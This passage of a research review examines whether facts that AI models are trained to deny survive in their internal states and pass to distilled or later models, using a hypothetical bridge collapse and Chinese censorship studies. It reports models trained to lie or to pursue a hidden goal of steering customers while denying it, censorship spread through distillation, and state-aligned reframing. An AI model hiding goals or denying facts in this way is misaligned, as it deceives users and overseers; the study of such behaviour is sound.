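Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more complex probes on about 150,000 conversations and tested them on answers to the same 90 questions. The probes scored at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge had rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and the deceptive ones may also share an official tone that a probe could detect.

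The new probes also did better on models trained to lie. They scored above 0.90 on five of eight such models. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues' study, where the best median score was 0.75. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to the probes used, and a denial as well trained as Model A's may be easier to detect than that study suggested.

### Which questions entered the test

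The 90 questions are not a fair sample of everything these models are trained to deny. A model told to choose the best-known aspects of each subject wrote 960 candidate questions. Qwen3-32B answered each one five times, and a judge scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 100, with refusals counted as 50. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

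Under this rule, a question that drew four false answers and one true one would average about 20, while one that the model always refused would average 50. The test therefore favours subjects on which the model lies over those it refuses to discuss. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions the model sometimes answered truthfully to ones it always refused, so the selection favoured hidden knowledge from the start.

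The choice of reference facts adds to the effect, because a fact entered the test only if GPT-4.1 mini produced it unprompted several times. For the Ostrey Bridge, the collapse and the death toll would probably qualify. The test would leave out the name of an engineer who had warned about the bridge in a local newsletter, which is the sort of fact a model could most easily lose or never learn.

Both figures come from the same questions, so the selection of questions does not explain the rise from 26% to 73%. But because of that selection, neither figure estimates how much censored knowledge these models hold in general.

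### Hidden by post-training, or never learned?

A Chinese model may not know a fact because the fact was missing from its pretraining text. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little about protests in Chinese online text. They also quote the regulator's report that one developer, BaiChuan, stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. If such measures kept a fact out of the model, honesty training could not recover it.

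The most direct check is to compare the model before and after post-training. If the base model is more likely to give the true account than the false one, and the public version is not, post-training caused the change. If neither version is more likely to give the true account, pretraining is probably the cause.

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, provides a small and awkward piece of evidence from a base model. He gave Qwen3-8B-Base 31 true statements on sensitive Chinese subjects, each with several false alternatives, and computed

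margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most probable false statement).

A positive margin means that the model assigns the true statement a higher probability than every alternative. In the base model, the margin was positive for only 14 of the 31 statements, including eight of the nine neutral ones and one of the five provocative ones. Post-training cannot have caused the 17 failures, because the base model had not yet undergone it.

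Those failures do not prove ignorance either. Sanchez takes the pattern to mean that the model suppresses what it knows as the framing becomes more provocative, but the statements differ in content as well as tone. The neutral one about Tiananmen says that the government sent in troops, while the provocative one says that China censors discussion of the massacre. The calculation also adds up the log-probability of every word, which penalises longer sentences, and the true statement in the provocative Tiananmen example is longer than some of the alternatives. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile, since 14 out of 31 is 45%, but a later table gives the same model a pass rate of 6.5% before any correction.

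Comparing censored facts with similar uncensored ones helps rule out general weakness as the cause of a model's errors. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) pairs questions this way, such as one about Tiananmen Square with one about the Kent State shootings. A model that knows the second event well but gets the first wrong is not simply bad at history, though its training text may have covered only Kent State.

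Frank also warns that a probe's ability to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones does not show that a model knows the facts it denies. A probe did this with 100% accuracy in all nine models he tested, but with only 48 questions and thousands of activations, a probe can also perfectly separate randomly labelled questions. Even a sound probe of this kind would show only that the model recognises a sensitive subject, which it can do without knowing what happened.

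A more informative experiment removed the direction in the activations that marks a question as politically sensitive. Three of the four models tested then gave accurate answers. The fourth stopped censoring its answers but described the wrong historical events in 72% of cases. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge was entangled with its censorship, so removing the censorship damaged the knowledge. The model may instead never have learned the events well, and the censorship had been hiding the gap.

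These tests work best together. If a base model prefers the true account, its public version denies it, and unrelated training restores it, post-training hid the fact. If the base model shows no sign of the fact but knows comparable events, and nothing restores the fact, it was probably never learned. Many facts will fit neither pattern, including most of the 27% that the smaller Qwen model still omitted or contradicted after honesty training. Nobody has reported running the full set of tests on these facts.

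All of this assumes that the auditor knows which subject to examine. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to do without that knowledge. They train a clean reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, the method's ranking of censored subjects scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, while a random order scored 0.16. The method could help an auditor find the bridge among thousands of other subjects, but the auditor would still have to test whether the model knows about the collapse.

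### From refusing to reframing

Newer models may refuse less but distort more. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that accept images and text, mostly on photographs of sensitive subjects. They recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's official account. One such answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade.

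The clearest change was across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, where state-aligned framing rose from 4.8% of responses to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose slightly to 4.6%. Frank found the same pattern in one family of text models, where refusals dropped from 25% to zero over three generations while answers moved towards the official narrative. Both changes would have looked like progress in an audit that counted only refusals.

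The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The Qwen models also differed in size and design, and four generations are too few for a strong statistical test. Human raters often disagreed about what counted as state-aligned. The AI judge that produced the main figures caught only 44% of the cases that most raters had marked, which suggests the true rates are higher. Frank found the opposite problem: AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did.

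Every model used state-aligned framing more often when questioned in Chinese than in English. The rates were about 16% in Chinese and about 6% in English, with lower rates for the two non-Chinese models. State media in the training text may contribute to this. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese.

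The move to reframing could affect what the models know because a fluent official account, unlike a refusal, resembles the coherent stories that displaced the truth most in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments. If developers produce reframing by training on such accounts, each generation might encode the truth less strongly than the last. Nobody has tested this by applying a truth probe to the successive Qwen models.

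One result suggests that the loss is limited. Qwen3.5-397B, from the newest generation in the audit, still stated 80.5% of Casademunt and colleagues' facts under the better prompting method. However, it is more than 40 times the size of the Qwen3.5 model that Yang and colleagues audited, and a smaller model may have retained less knowledge.

### What models say about themselves

Developers also train models in what to say about their own inner states, for example that they have no feelings, or that nobody knows whether they do. There is no agreed way to check whether such statements are true. Every measure used so far, from K to surviving belief, needs someone to label one version of the claim as correct. Without that label, neither a trained denial of feelings nor a trained claim to have them can be counted as an enforced falsehood.

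A model's statements about its goals are easier to check when researchers trained those goals into it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, only one of which had been trained to pursue it. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

Even then, the right label can be unclear. The researchers trained another model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The model denied the goal to both groups, and the probe flagged almost all the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may, in some sense, believe it has no such goal.

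## What does a student model inherit from a teacher that denies a fact?

Suppose the developer of Model B cannot copy Model A's weights and instead trains Model B to reproduce Model A's output. Model A is then the teacher and Model B the student. Distillation experiments test what a student learns from its teacher's output, but most measure only the student's answers. None appears to have measured a student's internal record of a public event that its teacher was trained to deny.

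### What the output carries

In distillation on sampled answers, the developer puts questions to the teacher, collects its replies and trains the student to predict them. For a reply y to a question x, the student's loss is

loss = −log p_S(y given x),

where p_S is the probability the student assigns. Suppose that Model A, asked what became of the Ostrey Bridge, answers "standing" 98% of the time and "collapsed" 2% of the time. A single reply will almost certainly be a denial, and the loss on it is lowest when the student gives "standing" a probability of 1. Even if the developer collects one reply to each of 50 differently worded questions, there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that the true answer never appears. A developer who always takes the teacher's most probable reply will never see it.

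In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) found that training a student on one teacher reply per question makes its answers less varied than the teacher's, while separately trained students still differ from one another. Two students of Model A might therefore disagree about the bridge because only one happened to be trained on a true reply.

In distillation on output probabilities, the student has to match the teacher's whole distribution. The usual loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

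KL(teacher, student) = Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) ÷ p_S(v)).

The sum runs over every possible next word v, and p_T is the teacher's probability. If Model B was trained on text about the collapse and gives "collapsed" a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.02 × log(0.02 ÷ 0.90) + 0.98 × log(0.98 ÷ 0.10), or 2.16. The loss falls to zero when Model B gives "collapsed" exactly 2%. If training pushes that probability down to 0.1%, the loss rises again to 0.04. The teacher's output probabilities can therefore preserve some information about the true answer that its sampled answers usually omit.

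Some developers use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. In the same example, its value is 3.20 for the student at 90% and 0.016 for the student at 0.1%. It penalises a student more for keeping the true answer, and less for giving it almost no probability, than the forward version does.

A student that has never read about the bridge can learn little from that trace. A 2% chance of collapse might only reflect how often bridges in the news fall down. If Model A gave 0.01% for other bridges, the difference would suggest that something had happened at Ostrey, but the student would still learn that the bridge is standing. With either method, the student cannot learn a fact from the teacher if that fact does not affect the teacher's output.

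Developers often combine distillation with ordinary training on real text. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the standard formula as

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the real next word) + α × KL(teacher, student),

where α sets how much the teacher counts. Suppose a newspaper report in the training text continues with "collapsed", and Model A gives that word 2%. With α = 0.5, the student's loss is lowest when it gives "collapsed" a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 51%. With α = 1, the best probability is 2%, even though the report is in the training text. Model A might do better than 2% in the middle of a newspaper report, however, because its denial training consisted of conversations. A student distilled on newspaper text could then learn the truth from a teacher that denies it when asked.

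He and colleagues found that the effect of distillation on factual recall depended on the stage of training. Moderate distillation improved recall in a 1-billion-parameter student that started from random weights. In mid-training, a later stage where the model keeps learning to predict text but from a smaller, better collection, no distillation setting beat ordinary training on recall. By then, an ordinarily trained student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of the fifth it was least certain about, so the facts it still had to learn were mostly ones the teacher could not help with. On the least certain fifth, distillation with α = 0.5 roughly halved the push towards the correct word.

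Their remedy trains the student on the teacher's predictions where the teacher is confident and on the real text elsewhere. It kept about 97% of the recall of ordinary training and improved reasoning by more than 60%. But it would fail with a teacher that denies a fact, such as Model A, which is confident and wrong about the bridge. Wherever Model A confidently predicted its denial, the method would train the student on that prediction instead of the newspaper's words.

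### A hidden ability that did not pass on

The best evidence on what happens to hidden content comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. The usual methods only suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student would inherit a suppressed ability.

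They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its ability in Korean. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They repeated the experiment on arithmetic with 300-million-parameter models, this time trying to remove multiplication and division. The only arithmetic in the oracle's training was addition and subtraction.

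In the first test, the oracle served as the teacher. One student was the model that had already learned Korean, and the other started from random weights. Lee and colleagues trained both to match the oracle's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero. The two students' outputs then looked alike, and neither student seemed to know Korean.

The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps and measured how quickly each improved. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, so that a poorly chosen rate would not make a model look less capable than it was. The pretrained student recovered its Korean quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean before. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Relearning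 speed therefore showed a difference between the students that was not visible in their outputs. A fair test of whether a model has lost knowledge requires comparing it with a similar model that never had that knowledge, and the oracle provided that comparison.

Half of the text that the random student processed during distillation was Korean, but it learned little of the language because it was trained to match the oracle's predictions rather than the actual next words. By the same logic, a student could process every newspaper report of the bridge collapse without learning about it, if the developer trained it only to match a teacher that did not predict the collapse.

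The second test was closer to Model A's case because the teacher had a hidden ability. Lee and colleagues used three different unlearning methods to suppress Korean or multiplication in a trained model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The students relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. The weakest result came from a poorly suppressed teacher, which still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best-suppressed teacher, and had lost more of its addition and subtraction.

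Between copying all of a teacher's weights and copying none, Lee and colleagues also tried mixtures:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed model's weights + α × β × random noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. A larger α made the removed ability harder to relearn, but the student then needed more distillation to recover the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. At the strongest setting, the removed ability was as hard for students to relearn as for a model retrained from scratch on filtered text, and the method used 60–80% of the compute that retraining did. The method also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in a pretrained 2-billion-parameter model, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by nearly 5%.

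These experiments tested suppressed abilities, not denied facts. Ability in Korean affects a model's prediction of every word in a Korean text, whereas knowledge of the bridge collapse affects its predictions in only a few sentences. The unlearning methods made their teachers uninformative or erratic on Korean, but denial training gives Model A a definite false answer, which a student can learn. The test of relearning speed would also need adapting, since any model can learn a single fact from a handful of examples. A researcher could retrain the student on the date of the collapse and check whether it also recovers the death toll.

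The main lesson probably still applies. If Model B starts from random weights and learns about the bridge only from Model A's output, Model A's hidden record will not help it, and a truth probe would find no such record in Model B.

### Thirty censored answers in a thousand

Most student models start from pretrained weights. DeepSeek made six smaller versions of its R1 model by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined whether these smaller models had inherited R1's censorship.

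The study collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three comparison models did not treat as unsafe. In 97% of cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and recited an official position, and in the rest it refused. The six distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts. Some drop was likely in any other model because the prompts were chosen based on R1's censorship. But selection cannot explain a drop this large, since R1 also censored more than 90% of new prompts in 86 of 96 subject categories.

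The students learned to reason from R1 without learning to censor. The most likely explanation is that few of the training examples concerned censored subjects, though Naseh and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the examples. They suggest that the training data may have included a few censored answers, because most of the remaining cases of censorship concerned Tiananmen Square.

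To find out how many censored answers it takes to make a student model censor too, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus varying numbers of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With ten of these replies, the student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship. The student also censored more answers on other sensitive subjects and more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions.

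Ten identical refusals had a stronger effect than ten varied official statements, producing censorship on 98.5% of the Taiwan questions. One repeated sentence is presumably easier to learn, and a refusal should also interfere less with what the student knows.

Naseh and colleagues measured answers, not internal knowledge. Their test recorded whether a reply was a refusal or a stock statement, so a distilled model could have passed it while making factual errors. Official statements about Taiwan's status also differ from the denial of a single checkable event. The study does show that sampled answers can easily transmit a denial when they mention the subject, and that they transmitted very little of it in DeepSeek's own distillation.

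We can only infer what a student retains after such training. The nearest evidence is Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' comparison of bare denials with coherent false accounts, in which a prompted model in effect served as the teacher. Judging by their results, a pretrained Model B would probably retain its knowledge of the collapse after training on thirty bare denials from Model A. After training on thousands of answers that all fit the alternative history, the collapse could score below the falsehood on a truth probe.

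### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student might also inherit a denial through subliminal learning, from text that never mentions the bridge. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure Cloud and colleagues used to discover the effect. Researchers give a teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers, and train a student on them. The student then tends to name the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that researchers have seen the effect in several models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA training.

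Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* recounts. One sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount ε. On a given text, its output then differs from the student's by about Jε, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

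Δ = η × Jᵀ(Jε),

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · ε = η × ‖Jε‖²,

which cannot be negative. The meaning of the text doesn't enter the calculation, so a list of numbers will do. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point in words: the data are meaningless in themselves but inform a student that shares the teacher's arbitrary internal connections.

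The calculation also suggests why a single denied fact might not transfer this way. Suppose one part of ε makes Model A deny the collapse and does nothing else. That part hardly changes the output on a list of numbers, so J multiplied by it is close to zero, and the training step barely copies it. A fondness for cats seems to be different. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced such traits to one direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the training data nearly stopped the transfer, and adding the direction to a model without the instruction was enough to produce the transfer.

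Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of hidden property in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some teachers on the questions of a science test, and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as an unusual number or a combination of common words. They then distilled each teacher into students from the same model family. The training material was either number lists or answers to general questions, and students learned from either sampled text or the teacher's output probabilities. None of the material contained the test questions or examples of the triggered refusal.

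Triggered refusals hardly passed to students through sampled text. The teachers refused 98.5–100% of triggered requests, but students trained on their text refused an average of 1.7%, slightly less than models with no such training. Other students learned from the teachers' output probabilities on general questions, including the probabilities of words the teachers did not write. With the most effective trigger, which combined common words, these students refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests.

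Model A's denial resembles these refusals because it appears only when a particular subject comes up. If the resemblance holds, sampled answers about cooking will not teach Model B to deny the collapse, but Model A's probabilities on the same cooking questions might. However, the most effective trigger used words that were common in the distillation text. Rarer triggers transferred less well, at 6.5% to 46%, and "Ostrey" would be rare in any text.

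Knowledge of the science test seemed to pass to students through every method, though the evidence for number lists is weak. Students that saw only number lists gained an average of 3.2 percentage points, but it is doubtful that most of this gain came from the teacher's knowledge of the test. Mansurov and colleagues ran a control for one student, which gained 3.5 points from the number lists of a teacher that had seen the test and 2 points from those of a teacher that had not. That difference is three questions out of 198, and most conditions had only one training run. Training on answers to general questions gave a clearer advantage of 5 points.

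On a second, easier science test, the same student scored nearly 9 points higher than the control after training on number lists from the trained teacher. That teacher had been trained on separate practice questions, so its students must have gained a general skill or habit of answering rather than the answers themselves. Neither result shows that a particular fact passed from teacher to student through unrelated text.

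No study appears to have tested whether a teacher can subliminally pass on a specific false belief or the denial of a specific fact. The nearest evidence is from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, in which Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that students of models trained to hide a trait admitted it more often than their teachers did, mainly when teacher and student shared a pretrained base.

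The broader side effects of denial training may pass to a student more easily than the denial itself. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one inclined to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen used only the correct answers to train students with different base models.

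The students took on their teachers' inclinations. In test scenarios, a smaller Qwen model chose the harmless option 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the other teacher. For an IBM Granite model, the figures were 52% and 28%. The two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of positions in their answers. Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap by 29% in the Qwen student and 59% in the Granite student. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and it did not extend to whether students refused harmful requests.

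Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that denial training could make Model A generally dishonest. If it did, Model B might inherit some of that dishonesty by training on Model A's correct answers about chemistry, while still reporting that the bridge collapsed. Nobody has tested this combination.

### Can a student correct its teacher?

Students sometimes outperform their teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels written by much smaller ones. They compared each student with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct labels:

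gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score).

When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks, the student typically recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, the student would score 70%. Changing the loss to favour confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the teacher, raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

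The large models could do this because pretraining had already taught them most of what the tasks required, and the flawed labels only had to bring it out. Model B is in a similar position if it was trained on the 2019 newspapers, but if nothing in its training data mentions the collapse, it has no basis for correcting its teacher.

Burns and colleagues also found that learning from a partly wrong teacher made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations. A linear probe fitted to correct labels scored 72% on average on the original large model's activations, and 78% after the model was trained on the small model's flawed labels. A large model trained fully on correct labels scored 82%.

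This is one of the few measurements of how a teacher's errors affect a student's internal representations, and the result is encouraging. But the tasks involved classification, such as judging sentiment, rather than recalling events. The small models' labels were also meant to be correct, and most were, whereas all of Model A's labels about the bridge are wrong.

Random errors are easier to overcome because they tend to cancel. If Model A described the collapse correctly in 60% of its answers and scattered the rest among 20 different stories, the truth would still be the commonest answer in the training data. For a simple linear model, Cui and Pei proved that a student's expected squared error has three parts:

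expected error = systematic error of the teacher + effect of random variation in its answers + noise in the test data.

Averaging k answers to each question divides the teacher's random variation by k but leaves its systematic error unchanged. If the systematic error contributes 9 and the random variation 4, the total is 13 with one answer per question and 9.25 with sixteen. Collecting more answers from Model A would only make the student reproduce the denial more precisely.

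Errors also differ in how easily a student can copy them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes a student as inheriting the errors it can represent and possibly filtering out the rest. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and initial tests suggested that students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate. A small model's mistakes can depend on quirks that a large model doesn't share, but any model can learn a rule like "the bridge never collapsed."

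Other explanations for students' success give little more reason to expect that a student would avoid learning the denial. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student has greater capacity, its training restricts how closely it can fit the labels, or training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Stopping early also might not prevent a denial, because 30 examples were enough to teach one.

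Some methods select which of the teacher's labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which studies teachers and data with systematic biases, proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. If the student was trained on Model A's answers, those examples could well include the denial. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses internal activations to estimate whether a label is correct. A developer could similarly check Model A's answers against a truth probe on Model B before training Model B on them. This would work only if Model B had already learned the fact and the developer thought to check.

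### The likely fate of the fact

The table applies these results to the Ostrey Bridge. "Experiment" marks an outcome that researchers have observed in a comparable case, named in the cell, and "inference" marks everything else.

| Student's starting weights | Teacher's signal | Other data the student sees | What the student answers | What it holds internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Output probabilities of Model A | No independent reports of the collapse | Denies the collapse (inference) | No record of it (experiment: Korean and arithmetic, Lee and colleagues) |
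| Random | Output probabilities of Model A, combined with ordinary training on real text | Newspaper reports | Either version, depending on the weight given to the teacher (inference) | A weakened record (inference) |
| Pretrained on the reports | Output probabilities of a model that never learned of the collapse | None | As if it had never heard of the collapse (experiment: Korean and arithmetic, Lee and colleagues) | A recoverable record (experiment: the same) |
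| Pretrained on the reports | Sampled answers, almost none about the bridge | None | Reports the collapse (experiment: DeepSeek's distilled models, Naseh and colleagues) | An intact record (inference) |
| Pretrained on the reports | Sampled answers, including a few dozen denials | Reasoning examples | Denies the collapse (experiment: Taiwan, Naseh and colleagues) | A mostly intact record (inference) |
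| Pretrained on the reports | Many sampled answers that fit the alternative history | None | Denies the collapse (experiment: false facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues) | The falsehood often ranks above the truth (experiment: the same) |
| Model A's weights from before the denial training | Sampled answers on other subjects | None | Reports the collapse (inference from triggered refusals, Mansurov and colleagues) | An intact record (inference) |
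| Model A's weights from before the denial training | Output probabilities on other subjects | None | May deny the collapse (inference from the same refusals) | An intact record (inference) |

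## What happens when a model's false statements enter a later model's pretraining text?

Unlike a developer who distils Model A into Model B, one who pretrains Model B on web pages may not know that Model A wrote some of them. Those pages are mixed in with the 2019 newspapers, so Model B has to learn to predict two accounts of the Ostrey Bridge. In experiments on contradictory training text, new models modestly favoured the truth over scattered errors but usually did not favour it over a consistent falsehood. This evidence covers how published text affects a later model's output, but not the model's internal record, and the false text did not come from a model trained to deny a fact.

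### How a denial gets into the text

The most ordinary route is that someone writes an article with a model's help and another model later uses it as a source. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this with four current models that wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. Each writer received 12 pieces of text, including six that gave a false version of the fact and two that gave the true one. From the third round, two of the 12 pieces were either articles from the previous round or outside texts, three-quarters of which were false.

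By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were reused as sources, compared with 85 of 96 when they were not. But fewer articles endorsed the claim with reuse (14) than without it (22). The writers had turned assertions into reports of what others said. For example, one article about a NASA briefing held in Washington reported that most community posts placed it in Houston.

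The increase was small, and six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. Replacing the false details in the returning articles with vague wording made little difference, because the outside texts still supplied those details. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the study does not show what a successor would learn from such articles. But Slocum and colleagues found that models can absorb plausible claims from documents labelled as false, so Model B might learn the denial from pages that only report it.

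False statements can also enter training text through encyclopedias, a more concentrated route because developers rely on them heavily. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles and change them, which produces a "fork". Prospect describes Ruwiki, a pro-Russian fork that also draws on the successor to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. A fork could change the entry on the Ostrey Bridge and leave the rest unchanged.

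A developer can also rewrite its training text on purpose. Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, said that the right had committed more political violence than the left since 2016. In June 2025 Musk called this "objectively false", although Grok had cited government data, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*. Within three days he promised an update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, the next Grok model would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result.

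Musk also asked users of X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. PolitiFact found numerous falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Musk later said on a podcast that Grok examines a page from Wikipedia, a book or a website, decides what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a way to clean up training data, while Fortune (2025) describes the same process in an article about xAI's encyclopedia.

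That encyclopedia, Grokipedia, is the part of the plan that the public can inspect. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports Musk's statement that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero found many entries were almost entirely copies, and the new material often lacked supporting sources. The entry on the singer Feist gave 2021 as the year her father died, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian songs.

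DiResta and Robertson counted over 6 million Grokipedia articles but found no sign that any had changed since 24 April (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). CHIP Online reported that updates had resumed by the end of September (*Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı*, 2026). In November, Adair still found many errors but credited the site with turning up obscure details (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026).

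None of these reports establishes whether xAI trained any Grok model on rewritten text. Other companies' AI systems do use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a count of roughly 356,000 references to it in AI systems' answers, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. But those systems looked up the pages while answering, which doesn't change their weights.

If one entry gives a mistaken death date, other pages are unlikely to repeat it. But if a developer told its model to deny the bridge collapse wherever the subject came up, the model's rewriting would replace the true reports with the same falsehood on every page that mentioned the collapse.

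### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this difference matters. The main experiment used 5,000 mathematics problems, such as factoring an expression or solving an equation. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on each version.

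Researchers usually measure such a network's preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This can make a network with no preference appear to favour the truth. Suppose a problem has one correct solution and ten wrong ones, and a network has learned only that half of the solutions in its training text are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution is ten times as probable as any single wrong one.

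Krestnikov's measure avoids this by counting every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

In the example, the share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 0.5. Any network that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gets this score, however many wrong answers there are. A share above 0.5 therefore indicates that the network favors correct solutions more than those frequencies would predict.

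The table compares the two measures. Pair accuracy is how often the correct solution beats the single wrong one in the training text.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

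Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter network put 59.0% of the probability on correct solutions, a modest preference and much smaller than its pair accuracy of 87.4% suggests. Smaller networks also gave probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares for correct solutions do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter network trained on no false solutions still put only 64.1% of the probability on correct ones.

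No network favoured the truth over the consistent false rule. The shares fall slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and a shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Larger networks, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, gave a similar result. The share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule. The preference for truth over random errors did not grow with size in this range, though these networks are all far smaller than today's leading models.

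Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Networks trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. Each original had only one altered counterpart, so the usual pairwise test was fair, although the altered paragraphs were slightly longer.

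### An explanation that failed, and an exception

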